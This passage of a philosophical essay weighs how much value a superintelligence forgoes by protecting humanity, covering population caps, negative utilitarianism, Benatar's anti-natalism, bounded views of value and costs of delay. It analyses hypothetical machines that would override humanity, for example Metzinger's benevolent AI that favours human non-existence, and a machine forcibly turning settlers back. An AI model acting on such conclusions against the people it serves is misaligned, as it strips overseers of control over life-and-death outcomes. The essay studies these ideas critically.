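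The sliver argument therefore needs a limit on what people may decide as well as on what they may own. Bostrom's preserve has such a limit, but the moral permissibility target has one only if morality requires the best use.

### Caps and the people they bind

Even if the guarantee capped humanity's territory at one galaxy, the population inside it could keep growing. Ord puts humanity's present power use at about 12 trillion watts, or roughly 1,500 watts per person, and the light of the Milky Way at 4 × 10^37 watts, which is enough for nearly 3 × 10^34 people at today's rate of use. At 1% growth a year, eight billion people would become that many in less than 6,000 years, if they could spread through the galaxy fast enough. Eventually they would have to have fewer children, use less power each, or expand beyond the border.

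Voluntary limits on population growth probably wouldn't last. If 99% of people kept their numbers steady and the other 1% grew by 1% a year, the growing group would become the majority in under 500 years. Copying people makes the problem worse. One reader's first reaction to *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* was that people would clone themselves to collect more shares. The author answered that the law could treat a person and their clones as one claimant.

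That answer leaves people free to reproduce and caps only what they may claim, so parents would share their portion with their children. Shulman and Bostrom discuss two stricter methods for a world where reproduction is very fast and cheap. Parents might have to set aside enough money to meet a child's needs before creating it, or the state might issue a limited number of permits to have children. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that applying such limits to humans as they are now would conflict with reproductive liberty. Sharing a family's portion avoids that conflict, but the people whose ancestors had the most children would be the poorest, through no choice of their own.

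Whether a cap harms anyone depends partly on how the machine enforces it. If people ask for a second galaxy and the machine refuses, it withholds a benefit, which most deontologists consider much less serious than doing harm. If settlers build their own ships and the machine turns them back by force, it interferes with people who were managing without it, and a strict harm constraint might forbid that. The machine could avoid most of these confrontations by settling the other galaxies first, since human travellers would have no claim to galaxies where others already lived.

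Light speed also makes the cap less of a burden than it sounds. Growth of 1% a year can't last, because even a frontier expanding as fast as light allows eventually adds little in proportion to what people already have. A sphere with a radius of a million light-years grows by only three parts in a million a year. A population confined to the Milky Way would have to stop growing somewhat sooner, but even without a cap it would soon have had to limit its numbers almost as strictly. Fewer humans would ever live, which is a real loss on the total view, though the galaxies they didn't take could hold other minds whose lives are as good or better.

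The strongest objection is that the cap will eventually bind people who never consented to it, because they will be born long after others agree to it. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about space and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary, which would give later generations a say. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* similarly suggests sharing out only the nearest thousand light-years now and letting later generations decide on each further shell. That first sphere contains roughly 16 million Suns' worth of starlight, a negligible part of what is within reach. But the outer shells stay empty if nobody allows the machine to use them in the meantime. If everything beyond the first sphere remains open to human claims, later generations can still take it all, and by then they may be so rich that only their unlimited wants are still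 unmet.

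## If human lives count as net negative

The costs of protecting humanity discussed so far come from what people occupy, own or forbid, and assume that human lives are good or at worst neutral. But some philosophers think that a typical human life, or any life, contains more bad than good. If they are right, keeping humans alive is itself a loss. A machine that did whatever is morally best might then favor human extinction even if nobody else had a use for the space.

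### When only humans fare badly

Häggström describes the starkest case in a footnote to his post about the Milky Way preserve. In it, an AI finds out that hedonistic utilitarianism is true and that every sentient being suffers more than it enjoys. Each life then lowers the total, so the best possible world has no sentient beings and a total of zero. The AI would therefore do its best to exterminate them all. Häggström sees no reason to rule this out. He and many others report being mostly happy, but he suspects that evolution may have left people badly deluded about how happy they are.

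The scenario depends on every mind faring badly. If only evolved creatures do, and engineers can make happy digital minds, the fractional loss is still L = (1 − h/v)/N, but h, the value of the human galaxy, is now negative. If the human galaxy is as bad as a galaxy of hedonium is good, h is −v and L is 2/N, or one in ten billion. For L to reach one half, the human galaxy would have to be about ten billion times as bad as a hedonium galaxy is good.

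Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution may have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose every chance of future offspring, whereas no single meal or mating brings so large a gain so quickly. But engineers could build digital minds whose pleasures are as strong as the worst torments. The argument from evolution therefore supports a bleak view of humans and other animals, but it is weak evidence about minds that never evolved.

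Many moral views give suffering extra weight without denying that lives can be good. Knutsson and Vinding (2024), in *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, use "suffering-focused" for views that give foremost priority to reducing suffering, usually severe suffering. A milder view, which Ord calls weak negative utilitarianism in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, lets happiness make up for suffering but gives suffering more weight. Suppose, using invented figures, that suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, and that the human galaxy holds half as much happiness as a galaxy of hedonium and half as much suffering as happiness. Then h = 0.5v − 10 × 0.25v = −2v, and L is 3/N, or about one in seven billion. Hedonium contains no suffering, so the extra weight doesn't change the value of the other galaxies.

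Protecting humanity becomes a large loss only on stronger views. On some of these, a few terrible lives can outweigh any number of good ones. On absolute negative utilitarianism, Ord's name for the strictest view, only suffering counts, so a life can never be better than nonexistence. The loss is also large if happiness counts but no possible mind can have enough of it to outweigh its suffering, as in Häggström's footnote.

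### Why it might be better never to exist

The best-known argument that coming into existence is always a harm comes from the philosopher David Benatar. Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm*, a reply to his critics, rests it on four claims:

1. Pain is bad when somebody feels it.
2. Pleasure is good when somebody feels it.
3. A lack of pain is good, even when nobody exists to enjoy it.
4. A lack of pleasure is bad only when somebody misses out on it.

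Benatar argues that never existing is better than existing in one respect and worse in none, however happy the life would have been. Someone who exists has some pain, which is worse than having none. They also have pleasure, but he thinks this is no advantage, because someone who never exists isn't deprived of it.

Benatar defends the four claims mainly by arguing that they explain common moral judgments. Most philosophers who write about future people accept a duty not to create a child who would be miserable, but no duty to create one who would be happy. People are sad about strangers who suffer far away, but nobody needs to mourn the happy inhabitants an empty planet might have had. If he is right that their absence is not bad, leaving 20 billion galaxies empty loses nothing.

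In *Benatar and Beyond*, Draper (2023) accepts all four claims but denies that the conclusion follows. Suppose Jane is a possible person whose pleasures would far outweigh her pains. Draper proposes that her pain would be bad whether or not she ever exists, while her pleasure has value only if she exists at some time. If she exists, the right standards count her pleasure and favour her life. If she never exists, the right standards leave her pleasure out and favour non-existence. Neither set has priority, so nobody can rank the two outcomes. Draper also points out that Benatar asks what is better for Jane, not whether the world is better with her in it. L measures the latter.

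Benatar thinks it would be better if humans and other species died out, but by not having children rather than by being killed. He argues that someone who already exists has an interest in continuing to live, so a life that was not worth starting can still be worth continuing. A machine that accepted his view would protect everyone now alive but prefer that no one else be born.

The philosopher Knutsson (2017) claims more directly that nothing has positive value for anyone. When he examines his own experiences, including what others would call peak moments, he finds mainly relief, sometimes with excitement about what comes next. If he called an afternoon at a spa pleasant, he would mean that it had fewer discomforts than usual. He grants that other people describe their experiences differently and thinks the dispute ultimately rests on fundamental judgments.

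Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines a superintelligence that reaches a similar conclusion out of kindness. (Anti-natalism is the view that it is wrong to have children.) The machine respects human interests, and people accept it as an authority on ethics. It learns that living creatures almost never reach even a neutral balance of good and bad experience, and that evolution has kept them from seeing this. It also infers that, by people's own standards, preventing suffering matters more than creating joy, because they think it more urgent to help someone who is suffering than to make a happy person happier. Nobody can suffer from not existing, so it concludes that non-existence is best for all future self-conscious beings on Earth. People can't accept this because of what Metzinger calls existence bias, an evolved drive to do almost anything to stay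 alive.

Metzinger offers the scenario as a tool for thinking and does not assign it a probability. He imagines a peaceful ending but expects people would immediately declare war on the machine. In his "Scenario 2", the machine instead helps people redesign their brains so that their lives become worth living.

The inference from urgency is the weakest step. Ord points out that people who suffer are usually worse off than people who don't, and many people think the worse off should come first. To separate relieving suffering from helping the worse off, he suggests choosing between sparing a very fortunate person a minor pain and giving some happiness to someone whose life is wretched. Anyone who would help the wretched person cares at least partly about who is worst off, which doesn't imply that joy has little value.

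### What people say about their lives

Häggström and Metzinger both rely on an empirical premise, and the most obvious evidence against it is that most people report being happy. Benatar discounts these reports for three reasons. People tend to recall good experiences more readily than bad ones and are too optimistic about the future. They also adapt, so someone who suffers a misfortune soon rates their life about as highly as before, even if nothing has improved. And they judge their lives by comparison with other people's, so they overlook hardships that everyone shares.

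Brooke Trisel objects that psychologists gathered much of this evidence from American students, and that some studies found no such optimism in Japan. Benatar answers that researchers found the same tendencies in children and mill workers, and that the Japanese studies tested only predictions about the future. Saul Smilansky notes that people report more happiness in societies where we would expect them to be happier, so their reports seem to reflect something real. Benatar replies that people everywhere might overrate their lives by a similar amount, and then better conditions would still produce higher ratings.

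That reply explains the pattern, but it doesn't show that the true figures are negative. If 5 out of 10 is neutral, someone who gives their life an 8 when it deserves a 6 is overrating a good life. Benatar tries to fill the gap by listing harms, including persistent pain, which 22% of primary care patients in a World Health Organization study had experienced during the previous year. He also judges lives against perfection, compared with which they are short and human understanding is meagre. But h is negative only if the balance is below zero, and falling short of perfection doesn't establish that.

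Benatar concedes that people cannot be wrong about whether they are feeling pain or pleasure at this moment, but he thinks they misjudge how well their lives are going overall. On a hedonistic view, in-the-moment reports would therefore be much better evidence than people's verdicts on their whole lives, and a superintelligence that could read brains might not need reports at all. It might find that the balance of pleasure and pain differs greatly from person to person, in which case neither "humans fare well" nor "humans fare badly" would describe everyone.

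### Dividing by zero

L divides the loss by the gap in value between the best achievable universe and an empty one. Under absolute negative utilitarianism, the value of a universe is minus the suffering in it, so no universe is better than an empty one. The gap is therefore zero, and L is undefined.

If the machine can't prevent some suffering, say on planets it reaches too late, the result is no better. Suppose this suffering comes to 5 units and protected humans add another 10. The best achievable universe is worth −5 and the protected one −15, so L = (−5 + 15) / (−5 − 0) = −2, but a negative loss makes no sense here. Forethought's scale, which also puts extinction at zero, fails on this view too, because no future with people in it can be better than extinction.

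Choosing a different zero point repairs the arithmetic. Suppose that, without any limit, people would settle the whole affectable universe and number 10^32, and that they would all suffer equally. (The figure is invented, and it is modest, since the starlight of the Milky Way alone could support more people than that.) Suppose that the machine instead keeps the rest of the universe empty and protects 10^10 people on Earth. Compared with the settled cosmos, the suffering it allows is

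10^10 / 10^32 = 10^-22

of what would otherwise have happened. Compared with an empty universe, all the remaining suffering is human, and protecting humanity is the only thing wrong with the world.

The two comparisons describe the same outcome, and which one to use depends on the alternative. If the alternative to the preserve is people spreading everywhere, 10^-22 is the useful figure. If the machine can reliably choose between an empty universe and an inhabited Earth, people spreading everywhere isn't an option, and comparing the preserve to it would be the mistake that Häggström's murder comparison was meant to expose.

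Even the tiny fraction depends on who lives inside the border and how far it extends. People might spread through the Milky Way, or their claims might grow with the frontier until they reached every galaxy. They may also bring animals, and although Bostrom meant his preserve to give animals a place to thrive, their lives may well be worse than human ones. Knutsson cites two experts, F. Bailey Norwood and Sara Shields, who rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They gave caged hens −8 and −7, and pigs −2 and −5. For chickens raised for meat, Norwood gave 3 and Shields −8, which shows how much such ratings depend on judgment. Wild animals may also fare badly, because many species have large numbers of offspring, most of which die young.

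The next table compares several protected regions with the settled cosmos of 10^32 people. It assumes that where there are animals, they suffer a thousand times as much in total as the people they live among. That multiplier is also invented.

| Who lives in the protected region | Suffering, in human lives' worth | Suffering as a fraction of the settled cosmos |
|---|---|---|
| ten billion people on Earth | 10^10 | 10^-22 |
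| the same people, with animals | 10^13 | 10^-19 |
| people throughout the Milky Way | 5 × 10^21 | 5 × 10^-11 |
| people and animals throughout the Milky Way | 5 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^-8 |
| people and animals in every reachable galaxy | 10^35 | 1,000 |

The third row is one in 20 billion, the same as the original sliver, because in that case people fill one galaxy as densely as they would have filled each of the others. The last row exceeds 1 because the settled cosmos used for comparison has no animals.

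A superintelligence might be able to lower these figures without removing anyone. Metzinger's doubt that it could free wild animals from suffering seems too pessimistic about a machine that could rebuild galaxies. The promise to the people inside the border is a harder limit. If they alone decide what happens there, the machine can't close their farms or redesign their wildlife unless they agree.

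### Killing everyone to end suffering

Critics often treat this line of reasoning as a refutation of negative utilitarianism. The view traces back to Karl Popper, who wrote that people should demand the least avoidable suffering for all instead of the greatest happiness. In 1958 R. N. Smart named it "negative utilitarianism" and objected that it would support destroying the world, since this would involve little suffering compared with that of ordinary life. According to Ord, Popper answered that he had only meant a rule of thumb for public policy. Knutsson traces the world destruction argument to 1955, when the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised it against his own theory.

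Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarianism, which many of the critics prefer, has an implication at least as hard to accept. Under that theory, it would be right to kill everyone and replace them with beings whose total well-being was slightly greater, even if the victims lived in a paradise without suffering. Dale Jamieson described this replacement argument in 1984, but Knutsson finds that philosophers have barely mentioned it since, while they continue to cite the world destruction argument. Bostrom's hedonium scenario is the same kind of case.

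Knutsson goes further and finds the negative version less objectionable. To him, killing to prevent something worse seems among the least objectionable kinds of killing, as when someone puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots an attacker. Killing to make room for happier beings seems much harder to justify. But the injured animal is already suffering badly, and the attacker is about to hurt someone. Most people who would die if someone destroyed the world are in neither position and want to live. Knutsson's main point doesn't depend on this comparison, since he only needs to show that traditional utilitarians are no better off. Someone who accepts a harm constraint can reject both theories.

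Negative utilitarians also argue that killing everyone would backfire. If only humans died, wild animals would have more room, and no one would be left to help them. Even if all life on Earth died, sentient creatures could evolve again, a worry the German philosopher Eduard von Hartmann raised in 1869. Knutsson adds, following the writer Brian Tomasik, that the most likely cause of complete human extinction is advanced AI, which might spread through space and create vastly more beings that suffer.

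These are good reasons for a person not to try it, but they are much weaker for a superintelligence, which could also remove the animals, keep watch in case life evolved again, and avoid making any minds that suffer. Another consideration Knutsson raises might still restrain it. In a very large universe, many similar agents may face similar choices, and on some theories of rational choice, each agent should treat its own decision as evidence of what the others will decide. A machine that overrode everyone else's values should then expect other agents to override its values elsewhere.

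Ord's main objection, which doesn't depend on killing, is that theories that give suffering extra weight can forbid choices that would make everyone better off. People often accept some suffering for greater happiness, for example when they sprint for a bus to get to the theatre on time. If everyone wanted to accept 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness, a theory that gave suffering more than twice the weight of happiness would forbid it. Absolute negative utilitarianism also permits taking nearly all the joy out of a flawless utopia, as long as nobody suffers. And if lives are bad on balance, Ord argues, the best healthcare system would usually be the one that saved the fewest people.

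Knutsson can reply that the theatregoer gains relief, not positive happiness, but Ord calls the idea that happiness adds nothing to a person's well-being "crazy". Knutsson (2016) criticises Ord's essay for making strong claims without caveats or references to published work that challenges them. A reply published by the Center for Reducing Suffering disputes Ord's claim that no mainstream philosopher has ever supported negative utilitarianism. Its counterexamples include J. W. N. Watkins, who called himself "sort of negative utilitarian". The number of supporters may affect how much credence a cautious programmer gives the view, but Ord's objections don't depend on that number.

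### Suffering reducers who want to keep humanity

Some writers who put suffering first oppose ending humanity. Vinding (2015), in *Anti-natalism and the future of suffering*, argues that people who want to minimise suffering have to engage with the world instead of opting out. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, rebuilds negative utilitarianism around needs instead of pleasure and pain, so that it no longer requires ending all sentient life.

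Gloor, in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, shares much of Metzinger's concern but doubts that an AI could work out ethics for people in the way Metzinger imagines. Its programmers would first have to decide what counts as ethics. If the AI inferred people's values from their choices, it would never discover an existence bias, because people choose to live. If it asked what wiser versions of them would want, the answer could depend on which of many ways it used to resolve their inconsistencies. People who rejected its conclusion even after hearing its honest arguments might reasonably suspect that its makers had built their own judgments into it. This is a particular problem for the moral rightness target, because a machine with that goal would act on its conclusion whether or not it had persuaded anyone.

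Gloor would rather aim for a future that has the broadest possible support, contains comparatively little suffering, and has safeguards against catastrophic failure. The need for broad support probably rules out universal anti-natalism, but Metzinger's Scenario 2 could meet it. Gloor would accept some suffering. He thinks it would be extremely uncooperative, for example, for suffering reducers to object if some people's idea of utopia includes rock climbing, with its moments of fear and aching muscles.

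A strict negative utilitarian can reach much the same position by the arithmetic that favoured the Milky Way preserve. Suppose that a project to end all sentient life succeeds with probability p. A project that spares ten billion people and keeps suffering out of the other galaxies succeeds with probability q, and failure in either case means the settled cosmos. The second project leaves less suffering on average whenever

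q(1 − 10^-22) > p.

So it needs only a very slightly better chance of success. It would surely have a much better one, since Metzinger himself expects people to go to war against the first.

Absolute negative utilitarianism is indifferent between an empty galaxy and one full of minds that never suffer, so its supporters could let others fill the other galaxies with hedonium if it worked reliably. Forethought notes that, from some suffering-focused perspectives, widespread settlement of other stars might be a moral catastrophe. With 10^32 hedonium minds, a fault that made one in 10^22 of them suffer as much as a human does would produce as much suffering as the ten billion people on Earth. A fault in one mind per million would produce 10^16 times as much. In such a future, suffering reducers could do far more good by checking the hedonium for faults than by emptying the preserve.

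## When a few bad lives outweigh a good cosmos

Human lives may be good on the whole and still include some terrible ones. If people filled a protected galaxy, even a very rare misfortune would ruin an enormous number of lives. On the linear view this hardly matters, because the misery in one galaxy is tiny compared with the good in the 20 billion others. But on some views, the misery of a small minority can cancel nearly all of that good.

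### A ceiling on the good

The linear view can seem fanatical. It prefers a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, and extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed common-sense utopia around one star. With 10^22 stars in reach, it rates the gamble about 10^17 times as highly. MacAskill and Moorhouse give this as one reason to consider bounded views, which put an upper limit on how good a future can be.

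If the ceiling on value applies to the universe as a whole, little changes. The universe probably extends far beyond what we can observe and may hold vast numbers of alien civilisations, so anything that starts from Earth makes only a tiny difference to the total. Over a short enough stretch, a curve that levels off is almost a straight line. Value is then roughly proportional to resources again, and one galaxy still provides only a tiny fraction of the achievable value.

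The ceiling matters if it applies to the difference humanity makes and is low enough for our descendants to get near it. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare humanity's domain to one bubble rising from the ocean floor. On views that apply the ceiling to the difference we make, only what happens inside our bubble counts, however many other bubbles there are. One drawback is that these views can rank one gamble above another that is at least as likely to reach every level of total value.

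### Subtracting before or after

A simple function with a ceiling of 1 is v(x) = x/(1 + x), where x is the amount of good, measured in stars' worth. One star's worth of good is a common-sense utopia, and one star's worth of bad is as bad as that utopia is good. One star's worth of good scores 0.5, and nine stars' worth scores 0.9.

Joint addition subtracts the bads from the goods and then applies the function. Separate addition applies the function to each and then subtracts the bads' score from the goods' score. Suppose one option has ten units of good and one of bad, and another has five units of good and no bad. Joint addition ranks the first higher, at 9/10, or 0.9, against 5/6, or about 0.83. Separate addition ranks the second higher, because it still scores 5/6 while the first scores 10/11 − 1/2, or about 0.41.

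At cosmic scale, the two methods differ far more. A flawless cosmos of 10^22 good stars scores almost 1 on both. Now let humans keep a galaxy of 10^11 stars that is one-millionth bad, which makes 100,000 stars' worth of misery. Joint addition subtracts 10^5 from about 10^22 and still gives almost 1. Separate addition scores the bads at

10^5 / (1 + 10^5) ≈ 0.99999,

and the total falls to about 0.00001. Nearly all the achievable value is lost.

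MacAskill and Moorhouse reach the same kind of result without choosing a function. They assume that a one-star utopia gets at least halfway to the ceiling and that the view treats goods and bads symmetrically. A star's worth of misery then removes at least half of the achievable value, so a fully settled cosmos falls short of mostly great if even one part in 10^22 of it is bad. The world's wealth is about $400 trillion, and the same fraction of that is four millionths of a cent.

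Suppose everything outside the human region is flawless and the region contains h stars' worth of misery. Separate addition then gives L = h/(1 + h). If the badness of misery has no ceiling, so that each star's worth subtracts 1, L is about h. The proportions in this table are invented.

| Protected region | Misery, in stars' worth | L, joint addition | L, separate addition | L, separate addition, no ceiling on misery |
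|---|---|---|---|---|
| a galaxy with no misery | 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Earth, with 1 in 100 of ten billion people miserable | 0.001 | almost 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| a galaxy, one part in 10^11 bad | 1 | almost 0 | 50% | 100% |
| a galaxy, one part in a million bad | 100,000 | almost 0 | 99.999% | 100,000 times the achievable value |

On the separate view, leaving territory to humans loses almost none of the achievable good in itself. If humans kept half of all the reachable galaxies and did nothing good with them, L would be only 10^-22, as long as nobody there was miserable. The loss depends on the total amount of misery, so a large region where misery is rare can be much worse than a small region where it is common.

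Misery does the same damage wherever it occurs. If one part in 10^17 of the hedonium went wrong and suffered, that would also make 100,000 stars' worth of misery and cancel nearly everything. Suppose there are b stars' worth of misery outside the human region that nobody can prevent. The best achievable value is then about 1/(1 + b), and

L = h / (1 + b + h).

If b is also 100,000, human misery halves a total that was already only 0.00001. If b is 10^11, L falls to one in a million. So human misery does great damage only if the rest of the cosmos is almost perfect.

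### When misery has no ceiling

It's hard to believe that there is a limit to how bad things can get. If a view scores good and bad separately and sets such a limit, a world already full of misery could improve with the addition of an arbitrarily large amount of further misery and a little good, because the extra misery would hardly lower the world's score and the good would raise it. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) held that more uncompensated suffering is always bad, and that its badness never declines.

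But limiting the good without limiting the bad leads to what Parfit called the Absurd Conclusion. Beard and Kaczmarek illustrate it in *On Theory X and What Matters Most* with his example of an enormous population in which one person in ten billion has a life not worth living and nearly everyone else lives very well. If the limit applies to each period of history separately, it would be very bad for all these people to live in one century but very good for the same number to live spread over ten billion centuries.

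Applying the ceiling to all of space and time at once removes this oddity, but Beard and Kaczmarek point out that a good population can then become very bad just by growing. With one part in ten billion bad, and misery subtracting without limit, the function above gives

- about 0.5 for one star
- 0.99998 for 100,000 stars, the best size
- 0 for ten billion stars
- −9 for a galaxy.

The people in the galaxy are no worse off on average than the people around the first star. Parfit concluded that there should be no ceiling on the good. Without one, value grows with resources again, and one galaxy's misery is negligible.

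### When variety sets the ceiling

A newer bounded view allows less damage. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), which MacAskill developed with Christian Tarsney, starts from the idea that near-copies of a good experience add less and less value. It represents all possible kinds of experience as a colour wheel. Each experience is a tiny light that brightens its own spot and a small area around it, and no spot can exceed a maximum brightness. Good and bad experiences light the wheel separately, and a world's value is the total good light minus the total bad light.

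If human misery could reach only a millionth of the wheel (an invented share), it could remove at most a millionth of the maximum value, however many people suffered. This assumes the view treats good and bad alike, which Forethought leaves open. If bad experiences simply added up without limit, human misery could again outweigh everything. *The saturation view some responses*, a follow-up post, suggests treating all suffering as one kind, which affects the whole wheel equally. The size of the loss would then depend on how much suffering it takes to get halfway to the limit. If it took ten billion stars' worth, the 100,000 stars' worth in the human galaxy would cause a loss of only one part in 100,000.

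### The worst-off and the tortured

Another view, which Parfit discusses as Maximin, says that the best outcome is the one whose worst-off people fare best. Suppose a hedonium mind has a welfare of 100 and the worst-off human has 20, where 0 is neutral and also stands for an empty universe. The hedonium cosmos scores 100 without humans and 20 with them, so L is 80%. A single person can cause this loss, even if that person's life is worth living.

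Parfit rejects Maximin for comparing populations of different sizes. He imagines that every nation except France dies out, leaving the French much worse off than before but still better off than the worst-off nation would have been. Maximin absurdly implies that this is an improvement. Parfit's objection applies here too, because a hedonium cosmos with humans and one without them usually hold different numbers of minds. People already alive also exist in both outcomes, and if welfare is measured over a whole life, those the machine kills early might be the worst-off of all. Maximin would then favor sparing them.

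Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, examines the view that one sufficiently tortured life outweighs any number of good lives. Unlike strict negative utilitarianism, this view lets happiness make up for milder suffering. He derives it from two main premises:

1. Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
2. For any group of good lives, enough lives slightly worse than nothing would make adding the whole lot a change for the worse.

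He also assumes that any two populations are comparable, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that unaffected bystanders make no difference to a comparison. If one tortured life were at least as good as a thousand slightly bad ones, then ten billion tortured lives would be at least as good as ten trillion slightly bad ones. The same would hold for any other number, which contradicts the first premise. So a single tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. By the second premise, some number of slightly bad lives outweighs any given group of good ones, so a single tortured life outweighs that group too.

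One such life in the protected region would make the whole cosmos worse than an empty one, so L would exceed 1. Dropping the assumption that any two populations can be compared weakens the result only slightly, since some fixed number of tortured lives would still outweigh all the good.

Mogensen doesn't endorse the conclusion. Some people find support for it in Ursula K. Le Guin's story of Omelas, a joyful city whose happiness depends on one child's abject misery. Mogensen thinks readers object because the city uses the child. When he imagines the child in a far-off country, suffering for unrelated reasons, he no longer feels that her misery outweighs the city's happiness. That version is closer to the Milky Way preserve, because the bliss in the other galaxies doesn't depend on human suffering.

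Mogensen adds that the threshold for a tortured life could be so extreme that perhaps nobody will ever live one. But in a galaxy of 10^22 people, even a lifetime risk of one in 10^20 (both figures are illustrative) would mean about a hundred tortured lives per generation. He also notes that a claim about which outcome is better doesn't settle what anyone should do, and that there may be independent reasons to conserve humanity.

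### Increasing returns

Protecting humanity might also seem expensive if value grows faster than resources, for example because larger civilisations can do things that smaller ones can't. Suppose value is resources raised to the power k. Losing one galaxy in 20 billion, or five parts in 100 billion, then gives

L = 1 − (1 − 5 × 10^-11)^k.

If k is 2, so that doubling the resources quadruples the value, L is one in ten billion. If k is 1,000, L is still only one in 20 million. L reaches one half when k is about 14 billion, at which point the last galaxy is worth as much as all the others combined. A machine with that value function would accept almost a 50% risk of losing everything to gain one more galaxy. Forethought calls views with increasing returns "ultra-fanatical" for accepting such risks, and considers them very implausible.

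There are also practical reasons to doubt increasing returns. Specialisation and trade make larger economies more productive, but galaxies that can never reach each other can't trade. A project that needed every galaxy would be an exception, but one that needed slightly fewer could go ahead without the Milky Way. If the number needed were equally likely to be anything from one to 20 billion, the chance of needing all of them would be one in 20 billion. Increasing returns alone therefore don't make the loss large.

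### Which way of adding is easier to believe

Joint addition keeps the loss tiny, but it has a tipping point where good and bad balance. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a million galaxies of misery, exactly enough galaxies of good to balance them, and one more star with a common-sense utopia. The extra star lifts the score from 0, the same as extinction, to at least 0.5. It seems strange that so small an addition could change the score of a whole cosmos so much.

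Human misery could tip the balance the other way. If good exceeded bad by 50,000 stars' worth in a cosmos of 10^22 stars, another 100,000 stars' worth of misery would take the score from almost 1 to almost −1. But this could happen only if good and bad were almost equal, and L compares the protected cosmos with the best achievable one, where good would vastly exceed bad. The possibility is a reason to doubt joint addition, but it is unlikely to cause the loss of most achievable value.

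The matching complaint against separate addition is that it gives tiny flaws absurd weight. A higher ceiling reduces that weight. If it took ten billion stars' worth of good or bad to get halfway, 100,000 stars' worth of misery would lower the score by one part in 100,000, as it does when all suffering counts as one kind. But a single utopian star would then score only one ten-billionth. The main appeal of a low ceiling was that such a utopia seems close to the best possible, and that same low ceiling is why one miserable star system has so much weight.

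Separate addition also requires deciding what to add. Suppose everyone in the human galaxy has a wonderful life but spends a thousandth of it in pain that is, moment for moment, as bad as the rest is good. If the view adds up whole lives, the galaxy contains no bads. If it adds up experiences, as Forethought leans towards doing in the Saturation View, the galaxy contains 100 million stars' worth of bads, and L is 99.999999% on the simple separate view. It's hard to have much confidence in L when the choice of unit can change it from almost nothing to almost everything.

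A machine that is unsure which view is right also has to compare the stakes on different views. If it scores extinction at 0 and the best achievable cosmos at 1 on every view, then a 1% credence in separate addition makes the expected loss about 1%, equal to losing 200 million galaxies on the linear view. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against this scale because it makes a view's weight depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to learn that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought, and anyone using this scale would have had to cut the linear view's weight to less than a billionth of what it had been.

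Another method MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest is to scale the views so that they match where they agree. The linear view and a bounded view with no limit on the badness of misery seem to agree about how bad suffering is, so 100,000 stars' worth of misery can count equally on both. If we give the linear view substantial credence, this loss is tiny beside the 10^22 stars' worth of good at stake on that view, and protecting humanity again gives up only a tiny share of the achievable good. MacAskill and Moorhouse draw no strong conclusion about how to compare views, but I find this method more convincing than the first.

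### Taking the misery away

A superintelligence could try to keep the human region free of misery by curing diseases, preventing violence and offering relief from any pain that people wanted to be rid of. None of this breaks a harm constraint, but on the separate view it may achieve very little. Cutting L from 99.999% to 1% would require reducing the misery from 100,000 stars' worth to a hundredth of one star's worth, a ten-million-fold reduction. If help worked perfectly but one miserable person in a thousand refused it, 100 stars' worth would remain and L would still be 99%.

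To go further, the machine would have to override people, perhaps by changing the brains of those who refused help or forbidding any way of life that sometimes ends in despair. A harm constraint would probably rule out the first, and the second would take away much of the freedom that makes human lives good. Forethought warns that a society too vigilant about moral error can become overbearing enough to do great harm. If the constraint gives way whenever breaking it would prevent misery, it won't protect people from a machine that thinks painless extinction would be a kindness.

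On the tortured-life view, the machine could do more with people's consent, since few would refuse a way out of extreme agony. Most might even agree beforehand to be rescued if they could no longer ask for help, but the machine would have to succeed every time.

If the aim is only to reduce the loss, giving people a smaller territory would help more than supervising them more strictly. With ten billion people on Earth and one in a hundred of them miserable, the loss would be only 0.1% on the separate view. A galaxy of people would have to keep misery down to one in 10^14 to keep the loss that low.

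## Waiting for humanity to agree

Reserving a small territory for humanity sacrifices little of the achievable good only if the superintelligence may use everything else. Suppose people keep only the Earth, but the superintelligence may not use any star other than the Sun until humanity consents. Waiting a thousand years for consent would lose almost nothing, but if humanity never consents, the other 20 billion galaxies stay empty.

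### Lives lost per second

The best-known estimate of the loss from delay comes from Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*. The Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around our own, holds roughly 10^13 stars. Bostrom used estimates that a planet-sized computer powered by a star could perform 10^42 operations per second and that a human brain performs about 10^17. At those rates, the supercluster could run 10^38 human minds at once. If each lives for a century, every century of delay loses 10^38 lives, or about 10^29 per second. Bostrom also gives a more conservative estimate that doesn't assume computers could host minds. With ten billion biological humans around each star, the loss is still more than 10^13 lives per second.

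Despite these numbers, Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than haste, because galaxies last for billions of years and the delays people can realistically cause last years or decades. He estimates that cutting existential risk (the risk that intelligent life from Earth dies out or permanently loses most of its potential) by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. A thousand-year wait loses 10^39 lives in the supercluster, but that is one in ten million of the 10^46 lives available if its stars shine for another ten billion years.

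Ord instead counts galaxies. The expansion of space carries about three of them out of reach every year, or thousands of stars every second, so waiting four months loses about one galaxy, as much as the Milky Way preserve does. The yearly loss is about one part in five billion of the affectable universe. Waiting a thousand years loses one part in five million, and losing 1% takes 50 million years. These percentages are much the same for ships travelling at any speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light.

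| Wait | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.00002% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |
| 150 billion years | all but 55 galaxies |

The energy wasted during the wait may matter even less than the loss of galaxies. Ord points out that stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as starlight. The light emitted before a machine arrived would be a small loss if the machine could get energy from ordinary matter more efficiently, perhaps by dropping it into black holes.

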